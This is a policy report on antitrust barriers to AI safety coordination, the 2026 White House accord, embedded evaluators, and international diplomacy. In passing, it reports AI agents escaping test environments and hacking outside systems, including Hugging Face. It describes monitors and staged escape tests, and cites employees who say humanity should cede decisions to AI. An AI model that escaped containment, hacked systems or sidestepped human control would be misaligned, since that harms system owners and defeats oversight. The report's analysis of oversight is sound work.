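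It also does not cover collective action by companies to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that they could lobby together for higher fees but could not stop work together, even to obtain legislation. Northlight and Calder, the two imaginary developers, could therefore campaign together for a legal speed limit on AI, but could not impose one on themselves until Congress acted.

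The July statement asked the US government to support an international effort, so it looks like a protected petition. Much of Amodei's essay also looks like one. But lobbying rights would not protect his second step, in which developers coordinate limits among themselves.

### The European rule

An American court victory would not settle the matter in Europe. EU competition law can apply to agreements made in California if they have substantial effects on the European market, and all four companies in the lawsuit have European customers.

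Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing, but without reaching an agreement. If the object is anticompetitive, the European Commission does not have to prove any effect, so the rule works rather like per se illegality. The article's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely fits a joint slowdown.

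Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 has a written exception. An agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- every restriction in it is indispensable
- it leaves room for competition in a substantial part of the market

Northlight and Calder could argue that a month's joint delay to fix a dangerous flaw gives customers a safer product, and that neither company would have waited alone. This argument is more promising than any that *Professional Engineers* leaves open. But companies normally have to decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

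Since *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that some restrictions with a legitimate public aim fall outside the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. In 2023 it ruled that this exception does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition, so the exception would help least with an agreement to pause AI development.

### Four things rivals might agree to do

The risk depends much more on what Northlight and Calder agree to do than on how sincerely they care about safety.

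| Joint action | United States | European Union | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for regulation | Noerr-Pennington protects it | A request restricts nothing by itself | Very low |
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason | Usually lawful if the reports leave out commercial plans | Low |
| Adopting a common test | Rule of reason | Usually lawful if the process is open and the test is optional | Low to moderate |
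| Delaying models | Possibly illegal per se | Probably an anticompetitive object, unless the exception applies | High |

*Asking for regulation* is safest because any restriction would come from the legislature. The main danger arises when the companies meet to prepare their request. If Northlight mentions there that it will delay its next model until spring, the lobbying does not excuse that remark.

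*Sharing incident reports* carries a similar danger. Northlight can tell Calder that its agents escaped through a flaw in a particular piece of software, and Calder can repair its own copy. Neither needs to know the other's release date or prices. In 2009 the European Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for an illegal exchange of information. A trusted intermediary can reduce the risk by removing commercial details, and the Frontier Model Forum already helps its members share safety information.

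*Adopting a common test* is ordinary standard-setting, which competition law usually tolerates because standards help customers. But companies can abuse it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They argued that this was protected lobbying because local governments routinely adopted the association's code, but the Supreme Court disagreed. A test for AI models would be safer if independent experts controlled it and start-ups and open-model developers could take part.

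A common standard can also become an upper limit on safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. If Northlight and Calder agreed that neither would do more than the common test demanded, they would break the law and make their models less safe.

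*Delaying models* is the hardest case, and the legal risk depends on how the agreement is designed. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, the developer pauses work on it, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and fix the problem, then resume work once the models meet set safety thresholds.

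If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If the companies sign a pausing contract, they risk per se treatment. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

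To work, a pause needs commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, and these same features prove that there was an agreement. In the earlier example, Northlight and Calder needed inspectors and penalties whenever the gain from racing alone was too large, and a contract that provided both would give a prosecutor strong evidence of an agreement.

Even an agreement on a fairly modest delay could raise antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that several companies might want to give the government longer than the 30-day preview in the president's June order, but fear losing ground to competitors if they do so alone. Agreeing to wait together would solve this problem, but antitrust fears would probably prevent such an agreement.

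### A narrow waiver or none

Amodei anticipated some of this when he wrote that the government did not have to join the developers' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption".

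The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman was talking about starting safety work, much of which a company can do alone or within existing law. Amodei also wanted rivals to coordinate limits on progress, which would expose them to legal risk under existing law. Taken literally, his waiver would not be enough, because permission to talk does not cover any agreement that might result. The Justice Department and the FTC could promise not to sue, but only Congress could stop subscribers from suing.

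A bill already before Congress would go further than Amodei's request. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with two members of the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including theft by China, help with biological weapons, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement. It would let companies share information about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

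The bill has real safeguards. Companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risks. But the companies would only have to notify the department, not wait for its approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so subscribers might never learn that an agreement had delayed the next model.

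Supporters cite cybersecurity as a precedent. Cybersecurity companies were also afraid to share information with competitors, so in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year. A Just Security article supporting the bill describes this history, and was written by people who advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute. The precedent is strong for sharing incident reports but weaker for agreeing to delays, because telling rivals about a virus does not reduce what a company sells to its customers.

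Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The administration has been unreceptive. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies as requesting a broad exemption. In business, a moat is whatever protects an established company from competition.

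The requests for regulation and for an exemption are compatible, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. Regulation would bind every developer, including those that refuse to cooperate, while an exemption would let the willing ones start before a law passed. A company that made both requests sincerely should be happy for its exemption to expire once the regulation took effect. Critics outside the government are at least as harsh as Ferguson. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

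For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists in November whether an agreement to slow down new capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One cited a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if regulators could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would soon excuse it for other causes, and doubted that *Professional Engineers* allowed such balancing. That expert preferred guidance because the agencies can easily withdraw it. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or count their answers, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than for measuring how common each view is.

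The agencies have been slow to provide this guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to ProMarket, a website on competition policy. They were still working on the new guidelines in July. In the meantime, companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask it to state in a "business review letter" whether it would object.

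### How much the law explains

The best evidence that antitrust law keeps developers from cooperating concerns distillation. American developers all lose when Chinese companies use it to copy their models, so they have little competitive reason to avoid working together against it. Yet Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that because of antitrust concerns its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The members would benefit from an exemption, but it is hard to see what else they would gain by leaving the problem unsolved.

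Joint testing shows a similar pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may prevent companies from doing the same with unreleased models. This evidence is weaker because a developer also has commercial reasons to hide an unreleased model from its closest rival.

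Competition law is a poor excuse for much of what the developers have not done. Jointly asking for regulation is the safest of the four cases, so antitrust lawyers would hardly have objected if Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had called for independent testing in a joint text instead of three separate plans. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues more broadly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

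Just Security rightly objects that business review letters often take months, which is too slow when researchers discover an urgent flaw. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have been asking for government action on collaboration for years, long enough to get a letter about a standing arrangement, such as a common test or an intermediary for incident reports. Although a favourable letter would not have protected them from private lawsuits, it would have made the remaining risk much easier to judge.

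An agreed delay, by contrast, carries a serious legal risk. Even public statements that promised no delay led subscribers to file the September lawsuit. An exemption would remove that risk and let Northlight and Calder sign an agreement to pause, but neither would slow down unless it believed that the other would keep the agreement and that Meridian would not overtake them both.

A law requiring every developer to stop at a specified threshold would deal with both problems. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors. Government penalties could also deter cheating. The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November as a principle for legislation would have these advantages over the voluntary coordination in his September essay. But Felstead thought such a law was unlikely in the near term.

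## The White House accord and what the developers did next, September to December 2026

President Trump did not want such a law. On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, he hosted a White House lunch for the heads of leading American AI companies and got them to sign a voluntary accord instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which press reports still called xAI), Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Sam Altman was on stage that day at OpenAI's developer conference. All four companies in the subscribers' lawsuit signed.

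The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures, and has two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains the second name. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord therefore covers AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people.

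The September text was public, unlike the one produced by an earlier round of talks. On 4 August the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how the government would review frontier models before launch, and it had no plans to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the talks resulted in a new voluntary framework and that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

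### Four layers of control

The accord says companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. For example, suppose Northlight, one of the imaginary developers, is testing a new model that starts probing a computer network outside its test environment.

1. *Internal controls* monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Northlight's monitoring software notices the probing and raises an alarm.
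2. *An internal team* checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems. It asks how the model could reach the network at all and confirms that engineers have closed the gap.
3. *An independent outside auditor or evaluator* assesses whether the controls work. It might stage a fake escape to see whether the alarm goes off.
4. *An independent committee of the board of directors* receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

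The clause about hacking is evidently a response to the summer's incidents. Mascellino notes that three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed that their models got out of test environments or into other people's systems.

The internal team and the board committee address a problem that became public while the executives were in Washington. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The staff who saw the danger could not overrule executives who wanted to move faster. A board committee that hears directly from the checkers lets them raise such warnings with someone other than those executives. This would help only if the directors had enough technical knowledge to recognise a serious warning and enough independence to delay a product over it.

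Publicly traded American companies have a similar system for their accounts. Managers run internal controls, an outside firm audits the books, and a committee of independent directors oversees the audit. The energy company Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, yet it collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public body to inspect auditors and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false reports. The accord has the same layers of oversight as Enron had, but it lacks both a public body to inspect the auditors and criminal liability for executives.

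The audit is also limited to whether a company's controls work as intended, and the company decides what they should do. If Northlight's controls are designed to detect ten kinds of dangerous behaviour and Calder's only three, both companies can pass.

### What the accord leaves out

All six companies had already accepted the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia did so a few months after the others. The accord is stronger than the Seoul text on who checks a company's work, but weaker on what the company must do if the results are bad.

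| | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| When must a company stop? | When no safeguard can bring the risk below the company's own threshold | No such condition reported |
| Outside checks | The company explains how outsiders take part, "if at all" | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Oversight inside the company | Staff and resources for the work | A separate checking team and an independent board committee |
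| Publication | A safety framework by a set date | No such duty reported |
| Companies | 16 from several continents, later 20 | Six, all American |

The accord's most striking omission is any limit on the pace of AI development. Only 17 days earlier, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had each endorsed some version of the idea. But Huang had spoken against a slowdown, and Trump promised on the morning of the signing not to "stifle" the technology. With a clause on pacing, the accord would have lost at least one signature and probably its host. Such a clause would also have carried the most risk under competition law, whereas a promise to hire an auditor restricts nobody's products. In effect, the accord adopted the least disputed part of Amodei's plan, which was to let outsiders in, and left pacing for later.

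The accord also has no penalties, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. There is no public verifier. The auditor reports to the company's board, so the public might never learn that an audit had gone badly, and no government body is responsible for comparing different companies' audits.

The list of signatories also has gaps. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though both train their own models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. No foreign developer signed, so Mistral and DeepSeek are not part of the accord. The absence of foreign developers suited the host, who rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in the same week, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But a company worried about being overtaken still faces the problem of Meridian, the capable developer outside the agreement.

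### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. He justified leaving the companies to police themselves by saying that it is very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But the third layer of his own accord depends on outsiders being able to get into them. Complexity is a good reason to use specialist inspectors, as governments do for nuclear power stations, rather than have none.

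The promises may have slightly more legal force than Trump suggested. American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and the FTC has often treated a broken public promise as deception, particularly on privacy. A developer that advertised an independent auditor and did not have one would be taking a legal risk. But much of the accord is too loosely worded to enforce this way. For example, it would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, which were the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

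Each signatory could describe the accord in a way that suited him. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start, but he and Amodei may well have meant different things, since Amodei had published a proposal for a federal regulator and Meta had refused to sign even the EU's voluntary code.

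The text allows for both readings. Supporters of legislation can cite its statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, while opponents can cite the companies' commitment, in the same sentence, to the measures regardless. A law was unlikely in the meantime. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who appeared on camera with the executives, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House's own AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive".

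Outside observers were divided over the accord. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step toward self-regulation that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the harm. The accord does almost nothing about the race, but it could make racing somewhat safer if the controls are good, because a company that catches an escaping model early does less damage.

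Meanwhile, developers faced possible liability even without new legislation from Congress. A class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law on computer access when its agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects lawsuits has its own reasons to want records of oversight by an auditor and a board committee.

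### Why the White House could get six signatures

The Paris and New Delhi summits had not produced a text in which developers made new promises about the safety of frontier models. The White House secured one at a lunch, and one obvious explanation is that, unlike the earlier hosts, it had power over every guest.

The American government had used that power several times in 2026. It had used an export order to switch off two of Anthropic's models for almost three weeks, and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another model. It also decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips, and it is a customer. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX among the companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon, after the department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for insisting on its own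 safeguards. No summit host could do any of this. Meta would have lost very little if Zuckerberg had annoyed Emmanuel Macron or Narendra Modi by not signing a summit text.

In the same appearance, Trump also offered the companies his backing for a rapid expansion of data centres, which many communities oppose, and described the accord as "a form of protection". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, does not record what he thought it protected against, but the companies had reason to worry about public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. With the midterm elections five weeks away, the president and the companies both needed to show that they were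 doing something. Some of the guests were also Trump's supporters. Brockman and his wife, for example, had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with him in 2025.

The White House's power only partly explains why the developers signed. In June the same administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release of Fable 5, but Anthropic released it anyway. The company gave way only after a legally binding order. In September the White House asked for much less, and many of the signatories could say they were already doing part of it.

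Two later texts help show whether developers sign because of the host's influence or because the request is mild. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles on developing AI responsibly. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that runs conferences, drafted the principles, which came from a meeting in Scotland two months earlier. King Charles III, who has no power over OpenAI, hosted the meeting.

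So developers will sign a mild text for almost any respectable host. The White House's power probably mattered more for getting all six companies to sign. Neither Meta nor SpaceXAI is among the companies that these reports name as signing the French or British text. Meta had also rejected the EU code, and Musk's company had signed only one of its three chapters, but both signed the accord. The White House could perhaps have used its influence to get a stronger text from the same six companies, but it did not want to.

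### What happened to the regular meetings

Only one promise in the accord requires the companies to act together, which is their agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. This goes a little further than signing the same text, because a company that stays away lets down the others as well as the public. But as reported, the promise has no timetable, no chair and no deadline for the first standard.

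No public account of such a meeting seems to have appeared by early December. This is weak evidence that none took place, because a meeting under the accord could easily go unnoticed. The August talks were private, and the companies' safety staff already see one another at the Frontier Model Forum. Without a public account, outsiders cannot tell whether the six companies are keeping the promise.

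Their lawyers may have advised caution on antitrust grounds. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. The six companies could safely discuss how to audit a monitoring system, but Trump's signature on the accord would not protect them if someone proposed a common release date.

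The White House moved on to a new body. Trump had said at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). An intelligence chief can find out a great deal about dangerous models, but most of what that office learns is secret, so the force is unlikely to become the public verifier that the accord lacks.

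### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most substantial change that autumn came from the embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman had promised on 12 September, before the accord existed. Both companies had made arrangements for them within about two months.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced that six people from METR had received nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

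OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools for examining what goes on inside models. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

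| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is embedded | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Can the company change a report? | It can require narrow redactions but has no veto | It can redact confidential information |
| Can the company delay a report? | No such right reported | It can request a delay |
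| Other outside evaluators | Less access and more limited rights to publish | Not covered by these agreements |

OpenAI's version brings in a wider range of skills. A team that looks for deception may miss a flaw that another finds by examining the model's internal workings, and a company would find it harder to win over four organisations than one. Anthropic's version gives its evaluators more freedom to investigate whatever problems they find, which matters because the worst problems are often ones that nobody thought to put in the agreement. For example, an evaluator at Northlight whose scope covers testing for biological risk might hear that the company has stopped reviewing its models' training experiments. The evaluator could look into it with broad access, but might have to ask Northlight's permission first if the scope were narrow.

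Delays may matter more than redactions. Suppose an assessor finds, a week before a release, that the company's monitoring misses one dangerous action in five. People could still learn of the problem in time from a report with the technical details redacted, but not from a complete report published two months later. OpenAI can only "request" a delay, so an assessor might refuse, but one that wants OpenAI to invite it back will think carefully before refusing often.

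Amodei wanted embedded evaluators mainly because they could verify an agreement on pacing. METR's presence in both companies is promising because its evaluators could report publicly on whether each company was keeping its promises without either seeing the other's secrets. But they would need access to both companies' training plans and computing budgets, which OpenAI's agreed scopes may not cover. There is also no pacing agreement yet for them to verify.

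These arrangements probably also satisfy the accord's third layer, or come close. The accord had little to do with them, since both promises came first. It may have more effect on Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which had not promised embedded evaluators in September but have now accepted some kind of outside auditor. Their progress is much harder to judge from public documents.

### The November dispute over human control

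The goodwill between the companies did not last long. On 25 November, eight weeks after the signing, Axios published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. It reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human abilities), and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

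Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Altman publicly supported keeping humans in charge. Neither named Anthropic, but the company responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the account, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as a self-driving car. The car makes life-critical decisions every second, but its passengers still choose where to go, and voters can still ban it. Axios stood by its report.

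The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines imply, because Axios reported the views of some employees, and a company with thousands of staff can employ people who disagree with its policy. Someone can also predict that humanity will hand over power while dreading it. According to Axios, some of the same employees made the much more controversial claim that humanity should hand over power in many cases, though not all. None of this establishes what Anthropic intends to do. Amodei's distinction works well for cars but less well for cases in between, such as an AI that decides which patients get a kidney or which suspects the police should watch, because that AI is both completing a task and governing people.

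Altman, Wang and Amodei had all said publicly that they wanted humans to stay in control, and they could have signed a one-sentence joint statement to that effect. Instead the episode became another contest over which company the public should trust, like the Super Bowl advertisements and OpenAI's boast about its guardrails earlier in the year. "Humans in charge" was a good slogan for such a contest because it didn't require any company to give anything up. None of the three companies named a decision that it would refuse to let its models make. Serious disagreement would probably appear if they had to list such decisions.

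### The joint statement on cryptography

Ten days later, on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic did publish a statement together without a host, titled *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages secret and proves that websites are genuine. They had told the US government before publishing the statement.

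The statement does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

Governments supported the main claim. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reported that British officials, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch.

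This was a common text, the third of the four degrees of joint position, between two companies whose leaders had taken opposite sides in a public quarrel the week before. For several reasons, it was easier to agree on than a text on pacing or human control.

The finding was narrow and technical, and a third party with the right mathematicians can check whether an algorithm has a weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to agree on who should govern AI or how dangerous it is. They had each made the discovery separately, so they did not have to divide the credit either.

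They also had a common interest in keeping the methods secret. The payoffs in the example of Northlight and Calder change completely when the choice is between withholding a dangerous method and publishing it. Suppose both companies get 6 if both withhold it. If only one publishes, it gets some fame and a great deal of blame, worth 2, and the other gets 1. If both publish, each gets 1. Once Calder has published, the secret is out, so Northlight gets 1 whatever it does. With *p* as the chance that Calder withholds, Northlight can expect

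6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*

from withholding and

2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

from publishing. Withholding is better whenever *p* is above zero. The two companies needed hardly any trust in each other, whereas pacing in the original example required a two-in-three chance that the rival would cooperate.

Telling the US government first probably helped in a third way, because officials who heard the same news from two companies could bring them together, or at least let each know that it was not alone. The companies have not said how they came to write one statement, so this is a guess. Prior notice also protected them from being accused of endangering the country for publicity, and gave the agencies time to prepare their advice. For decades, computer security researchers who find a flaw have told the people who can fix it, waited, and then published. The companies could follow this familiar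 procedure, and competition law was hardly an obstacle.

The statement had drawbacks. People who run computer systems cannot tell from it whether they are affected, so people speculated. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price, and the Financial Times had to report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online payments. The statement was also good advertising for both companies' unreleased models. The two developers can keep the findings secret only until a third makes the same discovery, which is a good reason to replace the algorithms quickly.

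OpenAI and Anthropic could probably repeat this kind of cooperation. If both found that their models could design a new pathogen, for example, they would have the same reasons to tell the government, withhold the method and warn the public together. A slowdown is different because a company that breaks the agreement gains customers and a technical lead. The joint statement required neither company to give up such advantages.

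## How governments tried to coordinate across countries, September to December 2026

Governments spent the autumn seeking agreements that would require someone to give something up, and they began without the two countries that train most of the world's frontier models.

On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay on pacing, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a short declaration calling for human control of frontier AI. They had recruited some of their allies by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre wrote to Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and had an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in."

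The text and its first signatories appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
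- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request is addressed to the wrong people, because only a law can make testing mandatory, though a company can promise to test its models. The third request is the most ambitious, but the word "explore" commits nobody to much. It would also revive the idea of shared thresholds, which ministers promised at Seoul but never delivered. Somebody would have to tell the new institution when a model had crossed a threshold, possibly months before the model's release.

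Twenty-two leaders signed at first, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Eight of the countries belong to the EU, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also joined. Only three of the sixteen companies that made the original Seoul commitments have their headquarters in any of the 20 countries.

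The United States and China did not sign the declaration. At first, neither did Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit, or any country that had already hosted one. A missing signature did not always mean refusal, since the declaration stayed open and France and Britain argued for much the same things that week. A day later, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The American position was clearer, because Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

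### Three executives at the Security Council

France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency, convened a meeting on AI on 23 September. Four guests spoke first: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, and then, by video, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Three of them represented companies based in the United States, and none represented a Chinese developer. China's ambassador was the only person there to speak for the other country with several frontier developers.

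Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the guests' proposals. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. He also wanted a fast, accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents, with secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This last proposal is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments and has the same weakness, because Altman did not say who would judge the evidence.

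Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and for ways to check what frontier models can do and whether states keep their commitments. Countries would notify one another of incidents that matter to global security. The ban and the tests come from the third step of his September essay, but Xinhua's account of the speech does not include the essay's speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

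Delangue spoke as the head of Hugging Face, which AI agents had attacked in July. He wanted developers to be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He also argued that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI systems as if they were people could frighten the public and should not drive decisions. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Delangue thought the greatest danger was powerful AI being concentrated in a few companies and countries, and he proposed more open-source AI as the remedy. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this remedy, but he was also the only executive there to describe an incident from the victim's side.

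Bengio came as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to give governments an assessment of AI that did not come from the companies selling it. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. He said countries needed a common definition of an incident before they could report incidents to each other.

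The executives appeared together, which is the weakest form of joint position. Their proposals overlapped a good deal, but they did not produce a common text. Even when addressing foreign ministers at the Council, Amodei compared Anthropic favorably with its competitors, saying it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks. Altman and Amodei both said their companies would slow down when safety required it. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models since endorsing a slower pace eleven days earlier.

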